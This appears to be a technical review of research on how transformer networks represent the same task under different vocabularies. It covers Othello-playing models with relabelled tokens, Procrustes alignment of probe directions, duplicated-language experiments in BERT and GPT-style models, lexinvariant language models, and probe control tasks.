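Games that share their tokens gave a very different result. In networks trained on both Classic and a game with different rules, a probe for one game could be used to edit the other game's board nearly as well as a matched probe. The directions that represent the board therefore depended much more on the tokens than on the rules. This may be because both games use the same unembedding matrix to compute token scores. A legal move to D6 has to raise the score of one token in Classic and a different token in Iago. If the two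 boards occupy different directions, the matrix can map each board to its own tokens without an extra step to check which game is being played.

### Finding the best rotation

Two sets of directions can form the same shape even when they are perpendicular to each other. For example, two identical wire models, one upright and one on its side, match exactly after one is rotated. Procrustes alignment finds the best rotation, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) contains the derivation.

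1. Put the Classic directions in the rows of a matrix X and the Iago directions in the rows of a matrix Y, so that a given row refers to the same square and the same state in both. Here each matrix has 192 rows and 512 columns.
2. Look for the matrix Q that minimises ‖Y − XQ‖², the sum of the squared distances between matching rows. Q must satisfy QᵀQ = I, which allows rotations and reflections but no stretching.
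3. Expand the square to get ‖Y‖² + ‖X‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Q has no effect on the first two terms, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible. The trace is the sum of the dot products between matching rows after the rotation.
4. Compute XᵀY and factor it as AΣBᵀ, where A and B are orthogonal matrices and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. This is the singular value decomposition.
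5. Set Q = ABᵀ. The trace then equals the sum of the entries of Σ. No other choice can exceed this, because it would multiply each entry by a number no greater than 1.

If every row has length 1, dividing that sum by the number of rows gives the average cosine similarity after alignment. For the Classic and Iago probes, this average was 0.98, which corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees.

Rotating a set of vectors does not change the angles between them, so two sets can match this closely only if their angles are nearly the same. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves the converse. If the dot products within two sets of vectors in D dimensions differ by at most ε overall, some rotation or reflection brings the sets within (2D)^¼ √ε of each other. The 0.98 therefore indicates that the directions for different squares are related in nearly the same way in Classic and Iago. If the network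 represents two neighbouring squares in similar directions in Classic, it also does so in Iago, although the tokens for those squares have changed.

### How much a rotation can match by chance

Procrustes alignment finds the best available fit even between unrelated sets of vectors. For example, if one set has two unit vectors 90 degrees apart and the other has two that are 60 degrees apart, the best rotation lines up the midpoints of the two pairs and leaves each vector 15 degrees from its partner. The average cosine similarity is then cos 15° ≈ 0.966, despite the 30-degree difference between the angles. Swapping the partners gives the same score, because a reflection achieves the same fit. With only two vectors in each set, even a very high score therefore doesn't show which vectors correspond.

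The same problem arises with 192 directions in 512 dimensions. A rotation in that space has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 parameters, more than the 98,304 numbers in either set of directions. If the directions within each set were perpendicular, a rotation could match the two sets perfectly, however their directions were paired. Random directions are close enough to perpendicular that a rotation could align two unrelated sets of this size to a cosine similarity of about 0.9, according to a calculation from random matrix theory.

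How well a rotation fits by chance depends mostly on the number of vectors per dimension. *DiffATS* (2026), a paper on generative models, calculates that Procrustes alignment removes about 44% of the squared distance between random subspaces when the matrices describing them have four times as many rows as columns. The probe matrices have fewer than half as many rows as columns, so a rotation has far more freedom to fit them.

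Chawla and colleagues therefore shuffled the probe directions, so that the rotation had to match directions for different things, and obtained an average cosine similarity of 0.68. This is the relevant comparison for the 0.98, since the 0.03 was measured before any fitting. Shuffled probes are a better baseline than random directions because they keep the structure of real probes. The three directions for a single square are related to one another because a classifier's output depends only on the differences between its scores. With the wrong pairing, the rotation has to map these related directions onto unrelated ones, which is presumably why shuffled probes align less well than random vectors would. The squared distance between unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the correct pairing leaves 0.04 and the shuffled one 0.64.

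A safer procedure is to fit the rotation on some data and measure the match on other data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tests this on synthetic 64-dimensional representations whose true correlation was set in advance. The experimenters fitted the alignment on 50,000 points and measured similarity on separate ones. Rotation recovered the true correlation with an average error of −0.004, while an unrestricted linear map, which can stretch and skew, overestimated it by 0.063 on average. Restricting the match to a rotation is therefore worthwhile, but the test had hundreds of points per dimension, so rotation may be less accurate with fewer.

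Holding out some of the squares would be a poor substitute in Othello. A rotation fitted on the directions for half the board would be well determined only within the space those directions span, so it could be wrong about the other half even if the two boards had exactly the same shape. Activations are a better source of data because every position in every game provides another pair. Chawla and colleagues used them for their second alignment.

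### One rotation for every layer

The mixed network can process the same game twice, once in Classic tokens and once in Iago tokens. The squares, the captures and the board after each move are identical, so activations at corresponding positions can be paired. A game of 59 input tokens yields 59 pairs at each layer, or 472 across all layers. Chawla and colleagues pooled the pairs from all layers and fitted a single rotation, Ω, to map Classic activations to Iago activations.

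The experimenters then used Ω to intervene on the network as it processed a game in Classic tokens. They applied Ω to the residual stream at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. If Ω turns one representation into the other, the network should output the legal moves in Iago tokens, even though it received only Classic ones.

It did so almost perfectly when the rotation took place at any of layers 1 to 7. The α score, measured against the Iago rules, stayed close to that of an ordinary Iago game throughout the game. Without the rotation, the network confidently predicted Classic tokens, and the score was −2.9. In a position with ten legal moves, that score means the network gives a typical legal Iago move a probability of about 1 in 16,000, when the correct figure is 1 in 10.

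Success at layer 1 is the least informative of these results, because even a network with entirely separate mechanisms for the two games could achieve it. The residual stream there still consists largely of token embeddings, and Ω may only replace each Classic embedding with the embedding of its Iago counterpart. A rotation in 512 dimensions has ample freedom to do this for at most 64 square tokens. The other seven layers would then receive something close to an ordinary Iago game and compute the board from it.

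The network has computed most of the board by the middle layers. In the related network trained on Classic and DelFlank, linear probes for Classic read the board with about 99% accuracy at layer 5. If the Classic–Iago network computes the board by a similar layer, a rotation at layer 5 acts on a board that already exists, and the three remaining layers would have little opportunity to reconstruct a long game from its tokens. More plausibly, the rotated activations contain a board in the form that these layers use for Iago.

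At layer 8, by contrast, the score was high for the first prediction and fell as the game went on. Layer 8 is the last layer, so a rotation there feeds directly into the unembedding matrix. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a late rotation can translate the output but cannot redirect the Classic computation that produced it. After one move, translating the output is nearly enough, but later in the game the activations also contain much structure that the network computed in Classic form.

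That cannot be the whole explanation, because the rotation must also fit the last layer imperfectly. If Ω matched the two sets of activations exactly at layer 8, the unembedding matrix would receive the same input as in an Iago game and produce the same predictions, however the earlier layers had computed that input. Chawla and colleagues also note that later layers are more specialised and that a rotation fitted on all the layers together suits them less well. The rest of the network can presumably correct a small misfit at an earlier layer, but no later layer can correct one at layer 8. Fitting a separate rotation for the last layer would show how much of the decline comes from fitting all the layers together.

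It is not very surprising that one rotation works at every depth, because layers only add to the residual stream, so a direction that represents a square at layer 3 can still represent it at layer 6. A shared rotation also doesn't require a close link between how the network represents tokens and how it represents boards. The square tokens take up at most 64 directions and the board at most 192, which together span no more than half of the 512 dimensions, so a single Ω could map the tokens in one part of the space and the boards in another.

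### Same tokens, different rules

High aligned similarity does not by itself prove that two games have the same rules. The other mixed networks pair Classic with NoMidFlip or DelFlank, which share its tokens but not all of its rules. DelFlank removes trapped discs from the board and has a different test for legal moves, yet it aligned with Classic above 0.90, not far below the 0.98 of Classic and Iago, which have identical rules. Classic and DelFlank both require tracking 64 squares, each in one of three states, and that common format may account for much of the similarity.

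NoMidFlip shows how a network can use similar representations for different rules. Suppose Black plays at one end of a row of three white discs and already has a disc at the other end. In Classic all three turn black, while in NoMidFlip the middle one stays white. The record of moves is the same and every move so far may be legal in both games, so the record often doesn't determine which board is correct. The network's best prediction is then a weighted average over the two games.

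Chawla and colleagues calculated the probability that each square's state would differ between the two games after such an ambiguous sequence. Squares with a higher probability had probe directions that were further apart. This probability accounted for 35% of the variation in the directions' similarity at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8. The directions for empty squares were nearly identical throughout, since neither game empties a square once a disc is on it.

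Chawla and colleagues also trained linear probes on the network's activations to estimate the probability that a sequence came from Classic. As a baseline, they gave another probe only a table of which move was played on which turn. The activation probes did no better than this baseline at layers 1 to 4, but were about 90% accurate from layer 5 on. The researchers then computed a vector pointing from Classic towards NoMidFlip. Adding it to the activations at layer 5 made moves consistent with NoMidFlip clearly more likely, but adding it at other layers had little effect.

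The intervention at layer 5 switched the rules that the network applied but hardly altered the board that later probes read, even on squares where the two games differ. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the two boards differ exactly where the rules conflict. Chawla and colleagues treat it as an open puzzle that linear methods may be unable to solve.

DelFlank allows many more sequences than Classic, so a sequence legal in both quickly becomes far more likely to come from Classic. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to remain ambiguous after five moves, 19 after ten, and at most about one after twelve. On sequences legal in both games, the DelFlank probe at layer 5 was only about 67% accurate, compared with 99% for the Classic probe. The network in effect treated these sequences as Classic and did not also maintain a full DelFlank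 board.

Steering the activations towards DelFlank in the first few layers achieved about three quarters of the possible change in predictions early in the game, but only about 30% by move 30. Steering at layer 1 also raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy in decoding the board at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%, and steering at layer 2 raised it to 75.8%. Steering at layer 5, the layer that mattered for NoMidFlip, had almost no effect.

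Aligned similarity would not have revealed these differences. It gave DelFlank a high score, even though the network selects one game early in that case and neglects the other's board. The interventions distinguish the cases better because their effects depend on how later layers use the activations.

### One mechanism or two

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the structure shared by Classic and Iago is "abstract rather than tied to surface form". The evidence supports this for the shape of the board representation, because the relations between squares persist through a complete change of token meanings, and the later layers can use a rotated Classic state as an Iago state. However, the directions depend on the tokens, since the two board representations are nearly at right angles before rotation.

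It is harder to tell whether the network runs one mechanism or two. A network could learn Classic in one part of its activation space and Iago in another, with separate weights that carry out the same steps at the same layers. Its board representations would align after a rotation. Applying that rotation partway through would move the state from the Classic part to the Iago part, where the Iago mechanism would complete the computation. This network would pass both tests even though its two mechanisms shared only the timing of their steps.

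Perpendicular directions do not rule out sharing either, because one neuron can respond to both. Disabling individual neurons or attention heads would be more informative. If the network has a single mechanism, damage that ruins its predictions for Classic should generally ruin those for Iago too, whereas two mechanisms could fail independently.

Another useful comparison is between the networks that learned Classic and Iago separately. They cannot share a mechanism, but they solved isomorphic tasks with the same architecture, so their representations of the board may well have similar shapes. If their probes also aligned at about 0.98, the same figure in the mixed network would be weak evidence of sharing. Lower alignment would suggest that learning both games together brings the representations closer. Chawla and colleagues have released both networks with their probes, along with copies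 of every network saved after 1, 5, 50, 150 and 250 passes through the data. Other researchers could use these to make the comparison and to trace when the two board representations in the mixed network came to match.

Chawla and colleagues trained every network only once, all with the same random seed, to save computation. The differences of 0.001 between the α scores of Classic and Iago are therefore too small to interpret, and the runs don't show how much the 0.98 would vary from one network to another. The experiment also used only one Iago permutation.

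All the networks had the same size and shape, and every mixture was split equally between two games. A network trained on a mixture with Iago in only one game out of a hundred might never form a complete second board, or might reuse more of the first. A network trained on many token assignments would eventually run out of perpendicular directions, because a full board needs up to 192 of them and 512 dimensions have room for only two boards of that size.

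## Duplicated vocabularies and when their representations coincide

When one network learns a task in two vocabularies, the same situation may produce nearly the same activations in both (a strict match) or activations that match only after a rotation (a looser one). Chawla and colleagues found the looser match for Classic and Iago. Two years earlier, in *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) had tested for the strict match and usually found none. Experiments with duplicated English have also mostly used the strict test, and their results depend heavily on how much of each copy the model is trained on.

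### Reading one language with another's probe

For mOthello (multilingual Othello), Hua and colleagues wrote 20 million games in three kinds of artificial language, assigning each game to one language at random. An atomic language has one token per move. A split language uses one to three tokens per move. A compositional language names the column and then the row, so the token for column A recurs in every move on that column. Any two atomic languages are exact relabelled copies of each other. Split and compositional languages keep the same game but change the length of the sequences, which makes them more like real languages.

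The network had the same design as the original Othello-GPT and was trained on nine passes through the data. Hua and colleagues then trained a two-layer probe to label each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations on 800 games in one language. They applied this probe, without further training, to the activations on games in the other language. If the probe still labeled the squares correctly, the two languages shared a representation in the strict sense.

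In a network trained on two atomic languages, the probe classified 96.5% of squares correctly in the language it was trained on and 52.7% in the other. Over a full game, always answering "empty" would be right about 46% of the time, and guessing from the turn number alone would be right roughly 55% of the time. The probe therefore carried over almost nothing about the board. Its accuracy across languages peaked at 57.8% near the start of the network and then declined, while accuracy within a language kept rising until layer 6, so the two representations of the board did not become more alike as the board became easier to decode.

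### A few shared tokens

Hua and colleagues next let the two languages share some anchor tokens, which stand for the same move in both. The table gives the probe's accuracy across languages, averaged over three training runs.

| Anchor tokens | Atomic and atomic | Atomic and split | Atomic and compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
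| 4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Four anchors were enough for every pair. The averages may hide an all-or-nothing effect in individual runs. For example, two runs at 0.97 and one at 0.53 would also average 0.82.

Anchors plausibly work because a shared token has a single row in the unembedding matrix, though Hua and colleagues did not test this explanation. If D6 is an anchor, the network has to raise the same output score in both languages whenever D6 is a legal move. It can do this most simply by representing the relevant squares in the same directions for both languages. Without anchors, each language has its own output rows, so nothing forces the network to represent the two boards the same way.

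Anchors also work when two languages are linked only through a third. In a network with three atomic languages, the first shared some tokens with the second and different ones with the third, while the second and third shared none. A probe still decoded the board across the second and third languages with 90% accuracy when each link had two anchors, and with 97% accuracy when each had four.

Interventions like those on the original Othello-GPT confirmed that the network used the information the probes decoded. Without an intervention, the predictions contained 2.68 errors on average. In a network whose languages did not align, intervening with the language's own probe reduced the average to 0.28, but using the other language's probe left it at 2.75. In an aligned network, the two probes worked almost equally well, with averages of 0.19 and 0.20 errors.

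Some languages can align without anchors, however. When Hua and colleagues trained a network on 20 atomic languages with no tokens in common, the languages formed clusters. Probes worked well between languages in the same cluster and badly between clusters. In nine runs with five languages and different random starts, clusters sometimes appeared, but the five languages never aligned completely. Which languages cluster together seems to be a matter of chance. It is less surprising that some do, because 512 dimensions cannot hold 20 mutually perpendicular board representations.

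### Why aligned boards did not bring transfer

If two languages share a representation of the board, one might expect further training in one language to improve predictions in the other. To test this, Hua and colleagues first trained networks on 460,000 games that all began with the same three moves, so the networks still had much to learn about other openings. They then fine-tuned the networks on 102,000 ordinary games in only one of the languages and measured how often the top prediction was a legal move in each language.

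Without anchors, only the fine-tuned language improved. With eight anchors, the board representations aligned well, but accuracy in the other language declined as training went on instead of improving. Hua and colleagues concluded that a shared representation is not enough for transfer.

They then changed the output so that the network read games in either of two languages but always predicted the next move in a third, common vocabulary. Fine-tuning on one atomic language now improved the other by the same amount. Transfer was somewhat weaker for pairs that included split or compositional languages. The probe's accuracy across the atomic languages was only about 90%, lower than anchors can achieve, so better alignment cannot explain the improved transfer.

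The output layer is the more likely cause. Fine-tuning on one language adjusts that language's output rows and the layers before them to work together. It also lowers the scores of the other language's tokens, as Lazić and colleagues found for tokens that never occur. As the earlier layers change, the other language's output rows fit them less well. If the two languages share an output vocabulary, they use the same rows, so any improvement after the input stage helps both.

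Hua and colleagues did not isolate this mechanism. One could test it by scoring the fine-tuned network on the square it chooses, whichever language's token it uses. If the network often picked a legal square but named it in the wrong language, the knowledge would have transferred and only the naming would have failed.

### Shared coordinates and equivalence up to rotation

The mOthello result may seem to conflict with the later finding that a single rotation maps Classic activations onto Iago ones. Write h_A(g) for the network's activations on a game g in language A, and h_B(g) for those on the same game in language B. The strict sense of a match, shared coordinates, requires for every game that

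h_B(g) ≈ h_A(g).

Equivalence up to rotation requires only that some orthogonal matrix Q, the same for every game, satisfies

h_B(g) ≈ h_A(g)Q.

When Q is the identity, the two languages share coordinates, and a probe trained on language A works on language B unchanged. For any other Q, the probe needs the rotated-back activations h_B(g)Qᵀ as input.

In a network with only two dimensions, the first number might record whether square D6 is occupied in language A, while the second number records it in language B. A probe that reads the first number would fail on B, even though rotating one representation by 90 degrees would make it identical to the other. Hua and colleagues tested whether the languages shared coordinates but never fitted a rotation, so their negative result does not rule out equivalent structure.

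Hua and colleagues did allow for one transformation. Some probes applied to a split or compositional language produced a nearly perfect board with black and white exchanged. The researchers counted these boards as correct because the exchange loses no information. The same reasoning applies to a rotation, which also loses none.

The two studies agree where they overlap. The Classic and Iago boards were almost perpendicular before the rotation, so a Classic probe would presumably have failed on Iago too. Nobody can tell from the published mOthello figures whether its unaligned boards would match after a rotation. Researchers could test this by fitting a rotation on paired activations from some games, applying it to activations from other games, and then running the original probe on the result. An accuracy near 97% would show that the two languages had the same structure in different coordinates.

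Chawla and colleagues summarise mOthello as finding that alignment across vocabularies requires anchor tokens. This is true at most when alignment means sharing coordinates, and even then the clusters among 20 languages are an exception. The experiments also differ in several other ways.

| | mOthello | MetaOthello (Classic and Iago) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | a separate set for each language | almost certainly one set with two meanings |
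| Training games | 20 million, divided among the languages | 20 million in each version |
| Passes through the data | 9 | 250 |
| Updates to the weights | about 176,000 | about 2.4 million |
| Probe | two-layer; black, white or empty | linear; mover's disc, opponent's disc or empty |
| Games used to train each probe | 800 | 100,000 |
| Training runs | three for each anchor result | one |

The Classic and Iago board representations in MetaOthello were still perpendicular after about 14 times as many updates, so short training is probably not why the mOthello languages did not align. The vocabularies may matter more. Most tokens change meaning between the MetaOthello games, which is the opposite of an anchor and could make the two board representations less aligned. However, a random permutation of 64 squares leaves one in place on average, so Iago may contain an accidental anchor, although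 one anchor was not enough to align the languages reliably in mOthello.

Shared coordinates are stronger evidence that a network uses one mechanism than a match after rotation. Two separate mechanisms could match after a rotation, but nothing would make them use the same directions. In the aligned mOthello networks, an edit made with one language's probe had the intended effect in the other, so the later layers must have used the same directions for both. That transfer failed indicates that this sharing stopped somewhere before the output.

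### Fake English

The idea of a duplicated language comes from earlier work on multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. BERT is trained to fill in masked words. The multilingual version's training data had no text labeled as a translation, yet when researchers fine-tuned the model for a task in English, it could often do the task in other languages. Some researchers suspected that names, numbers and word pieces common to several languages led the model to represent those languages similarly.

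To test this, K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, created Fake-English by adding a large constant to the code number of every character in English Wikipedia. Fake-English had the grammar and word frequencies of English but shared no characters with any other text. They trained BERT models on pairs of languages, with about a gigabyte of text for most of them. They then fine-tuned each model in one language and tested it in the other.

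In XNLI, one of the tasks, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained on English and Fake-English, but fine-tuned only on Fake-English, scored 78.0% on Fake-English and 77.5% on English. At recognising the names of people and places, it scored 78.9 out of 100 on Fake-English and 76.6 on English. When Fake-English replaced English in pairs with real languages, XNLI scores also fell only slightly, by 1.4 points for transfer to Spanish, 0.7 for Russian and 0.5 for Hindi.

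Changes that broke the languages' structure hurt transfer more. Shuffling the words within sentences as thoroughly as the experiment allowed reduced XNLI accuracy from 70.9% to 62.5% for Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% for Hindi. When K and colleagues replaced the second language with random words drawn at their natural frequencies, accuracy fell to between 34% and 36%. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%, so word frequencies alone were not enough for transfer.

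Transfer succeeded with Fake-English, whereas in mOthello fine-tuning on one language did not help the other. XNLI has the same three answers in every language, so a fine-tuned BERT model maps its activations to one set of output labels, much like the mOthello network with a common output vocabulary. Both results therefore fit the explanation that separate output tokens blocked transfer in mOthello. K and colleagues did not measure the geometry of the representations in these tests, so we can infer little about it from the Fake-English result.

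Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, measured this by training a very small BERT, with 64-dimensional vectors, on an easy-to-read English New Testament of about 17,000 sentences. To make the fake copy, they added 2,048 to every token's ID, which doubled the vocabulary to 4,096. Each sentence appeared in both versions, and they repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

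Their multilinguality score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how often the nearest vector in the other language belongs to the correct word or sentence, averaged over the input layer and layer 8. Like the mOthello probe, it tests for shared coordinates without correcting for a rotation between the languages. The standard model scored 0.70, even though no ordinary word had the same token in both languages.

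English and the copy still shared other parts of the model. BERT adds a vector for each position in a sentence, and these vectors were the same for both languages. The languages also shared special tokens, such as the one that marks a masked word. In training, BERT sometimes replaces a word with a random one, which could come from either language. Dufter and Schütze removed these links one at a time and in combination.

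| Change to the standard model | Multilinguality score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Separate special tokens | 0.66 |
| No random replacements | 0.68 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 |
| All three changes | 0.12 |
| A much larger network | 0.58 |
| A much larger network with all three changes | 0.00 |

The models fitted their training text well throughout. The larger network with all three changes fitted it best, yet its representations of the two copies had no measurable alignment. Dufter and Schütze infer that a small model has to save capacity by handling both languages together, whereas a large one can learn them separately. The clusters in mOthello are consistent with this, since a network needs much more capacity to learn 20 languages than two.

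Alignment also depended on whether the two languages shared the same text. When Dufter and Schütze gave English one half of the New Testament and the copy the other half, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.25. This may help explain why other experiments with balanced copies found less alignment, since each game in mOthello appeared in only one language. Parallel text may also have contributed to the success of K and colleagues, who made Fake-English from English Wikipedia.

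Reversing the word order of every sentence in the copy reduced the score to 0.01. The reversed language is as regular as the original and the reversal is exactly invertible, so isomorphism in this broad sense is not enough to produce shared coordinates. A relabelled copy uses every position in the same way as the original, but a model that processes position vectors from left to right has to treat a reversed copy differently.

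### When one copy dominates

Schäfer and colleagues applied the method to a GPT-style model, which predicts the next token as Othello-GPT does. Their model had 85 million parameters, excluding its token vectors, and they trained it on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. They duplicated its vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens and varied how much of the text used each copy.

They measured performance by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

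| Training data | Perplexity on copy 1 | Perplexity on copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 only, 1.2 billion tokens | 21.9 | – |
| Copy 1 only, half as many tokens | 25.3 | – |
| Copy 1 only, a tenth as many tokens | 48.4 | – |
| Both copies, 50% each | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Copy 1 90%, copy 2 10% | 22.5 | 32.8 |

With equal shares, the model did worse on each copy than a model trained only on that copy's half of the text, so seeing the other half under different names did some harm. With a 90/10 split, the model did much better on the rarer copy than a model trained on that copy alone, with a perplexity of 32.8 instead of 48.4. Such a model would have needed about twice as much text to match it. On the common copy, the model trained on both did no worse than one trained on the same amount of that copy alone.

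The imbalance also brought the representations closer together. With equal shares, the vectors for corresponding tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02. In an unbalanced model this rose to 0.28, although the paper gives the split as 90/10 in one place and 95/5 in another. The gradients produced by corresponding sentences had a similarity of 0.07 with equal shares and 0.53 with the 90/10 split, so a training step that improved one copy was much more likely to improve the other.

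Activations in the middle layers are harder to interpret. At layer 10 of 12, the similarity between the copies' activations rose from 0.46 with equal shares to 0.90 with unequal shares, but at layer 4 it was already 0.88 with equal shares. English sentences and their French translations also reached 0.88 at layer 4 in a model with separate vocabularies. Much of this similarity must therefore come from something other than an exact match between the copies, such as a component that most activations have in common. The differences in similarity between the two splits are more informative than the absolute values.

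None of these measures accounts for rotation, so the balanced copies could still have the same geometry in different coordinates. Procrustes alignment would be a more demanding test here than in Othello, because there are about 16,000 pairs of token vectors and only 768 dimensions.

It is less certain why imbalance should help. A copy that supplies a tenth of the text gives the model little opportunity to build a second set of mechanisms, so mapping the copy's tokens onto the existing mechanisms may be the quickest way to reduce the loss. When two copies are equally common, the model learns both at the same time, so neither is established before the other.

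Results were similar with more copies. With ten equally common copies, a model did about as well on each as if it had trained on that copy alone with 1.7 times as much of its text. When one copy made up half the data and the other nine shared the rest, the figure for the rarer copies rose to about 3.6. The benefit of imbalance also grew with model size and training length. After 4.8 billion tokens, a model trained on the 90/10 split predicted both copies, even the rare one, better than a model trained on equal shares.

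Schäfer and colleagues found that imbalance helped even when the totals were equal. They trained a model with a 90/10 split for the first half of training and reversed the split for the second half. With three times the usual amount of text, this produced perplexities of 21.5 and 19.3 on the two copies, compared with 22.2 on both under a constant equal split.

When training switched completely from one copy to the other, perplexity on the first copy eventually exceeded one billion. Guessing uniformly among all 32,000 or so tokens would have given a perplexity of about 32,000, so the model was assigning extremely low probability to the tokens that no longer appeared in training. This is an extreme case of what may have happened in mOthello, where fine-tuning on one language also lowered accuracy in the other.

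These gains only partly carried over to English and French. With separate vocabularies and 10% French, the model's French perplexity was 31.9, compared with 34.1 for a model trained on the same French text alone. Sharing the tokens common to both languages reduced it to 29.0. But training on unequal amounts of the two languages did not consistently bring their activations closer, and its benefit to the rarer language shrank or disappeared with longer training. Copies of one language show how much sharing is possible when the structures match exactly, but real languages share much less.

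### Aligning the copies before training

*PREALIGN* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a still more uneven mixture, training a GPT-style model of about 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million of a duplicate called English-Clone. The vectors of corresponding tokens grew more similar during training, although the two copies shared no tokens. The model reached a perplexity of 21.6 on the clone, compared with 47.2 for a model trained on the clone text alone and 16.2 for one given 10 billion clone tokens.

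The effect on other tasks depended on what the model had to produce. After fine-tuning in English, it scored 79.8% on XNLI in English and 74.9% in the clone. Li and colleagues also taught it invented facts in English and asked it to pick the true statement from four written in the clone. It was right 26.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

This is the same division as in mOthello. XNLI uses shared labels, while judging a statement in the clone requires probabilities for clone tokens. The knowledge test is also harder in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a second experiment supports it. Before the main training, Li and colleagues trained the model to give corresponding words similar vectors at every layer, including the output rows. During the main training, they helped maintain this match by replacing 5% of input words with their counterparts, while the model still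 had to predict the original language.

Accuracy on the invented facts then rose to 90.3%, and perplexity on the clone fell to 16.5, almost as good as with a hundred times more clone text. These figures come from the paper's tables; a passage in its text gives a smaller rise in accuracy, from 27.7% to 64.6%. Aligning the words during the main training instead left accuracy at 26.5%, and aligning them afterwards raised it only to 28.4%. Early alignment without the word replacements gave 85.7% accuracy, so most of the gain came from the early alignment. Aligning only the most frequent quarter of the vocabulary still gave 80.2%.

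Larger models may share facts where small ones fail to. In ordinary joint training on English, Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian, a model with 150 million parameters scored 25% to 27% on the invented facts in the four other languages, while one with 1.3 billion scored 44% to 50%. The experiments with duplicated English date from 2019 to 2024 and used models far smaller than current ones, so their low scores are weak evidence of how a large model would perform.

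### A new vocabulary for every sequence

If the number of copies grows without limit, the model never sees the same vocabulary twice. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, trained such a model by giving every token a new random vector in each sequence. A token kept its vector throughout the sequence, and the model also used that vector to predict the token. The model therefore had to work out each token's identity from the pattern of repetitions.

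A lexinvariant model gives a sequence the same probability under every renaming:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every permutation π.

If its tokens are characters, it gives "a big banana" exactly the same probability as "e cop cekeke", which has the same pattern of repeated letters. An ordinary language model gives different probabilities to an English text and its relabelled copy.

Suppose a language contains only the texts "babbbb" and "ababab", which are equally likely. After "aba", a lexinvariant model cannot distinguish "ababab" from "abaaaa", which is the other text with its letters exchanged, so it has to give "a" and "b" equal probability as the next letter. If the next letter is "b", only "ababab" remains possible, and the model can predict the rest with certainty.

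In general, the ideal lexinvariant model considers every possible renaming, weights each by how well it explains the text so far, and averages their predictions. Huang and colleagues proved that its predictions approach those of an ideal ordinary model as the text gets longer. With a vocabulary of d tokens and a text of T tokens, the average difference between the two sets of predictions is, with high probability, at most of the order of

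(d/T)^¼,

apart from logarithmic factors. The proof depends on the fact that each new token either helps to identify the renaming or has similar probabilities under all the renamings that are still plausible. The model may never identify the renaming completely, but any uncertainty that remains has little effect on its predictions. The symmetries of the Othello board, which leave D6 and F4 indistinguishable, are an example.

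The guarantee is weak for short texts. Because of the fourth root, halving the bound requires 16 times as much text, and a larger vocabulary requires proportionally more. Vocabulary size had the same effect in experiments by Huang and colleagues, who used a transformer with 150 million parameters and sequences of 512 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 130 characters, the transformer's perplexity was 3.38 by the end of a sequence, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. With 32,000 word pieces, the gap between the two models closed much more slowly, because few word pieces occur more than once in such a short text. The gap also closed faster on computer code than on Wikipedia articles, probably because code is more regular.

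The network also seems to have translated each text into a common form. Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer probe to identify the original character from the final layer's activations, even though the character's input vector was different in every sequence. They gave the model English text in which a substitution cipher had replaced each letter with another symbol, and combined the probe's predictions over a window of 100 characters to recover the key. By the end of the sequence, the recovered key was 99.6% correct on average over 1,000 texts.

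The same probe worked for every new set of random vectors, which makes this a broader version of the mOthello test. A network that sees two vocabularies equally often can store a separate representation for each, and in most of these experiments it largely did. When every sequence has a new vocabulary, the network can't reuse what it learns about any one of them, so the only representation it can reuse across texts is a single code for the underlying characters.

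## Changing the meanings that a probe is asked to read

Using a relabelled corpus requires training a new network. A design that needs less compute keeps the network and its input the same and changes only the answers that a probe learns to give. If a probe learns a second, equally complicated set of answers from the same activations just as well, its success with the first set shows little about the model.

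### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed an early version of this design in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. One of their tasks was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it fixed. If "dog" drew the label for adverbs, then "dog" counted as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help in predicting such labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined

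selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real labels, but it could memorise random labels for most of the vocabulary. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units lowered its accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% and left its accuracy on the real ones almost unchanged, at 97.2%.

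Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their parts of speech without reading grammar from the activations.

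The measure has drawn criticism because it depends on the probe's size and training. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This count reflects both the final accuracy and how hard the labels are to learn, and the paper reports that it doesn't require tuning the probe's size or training.

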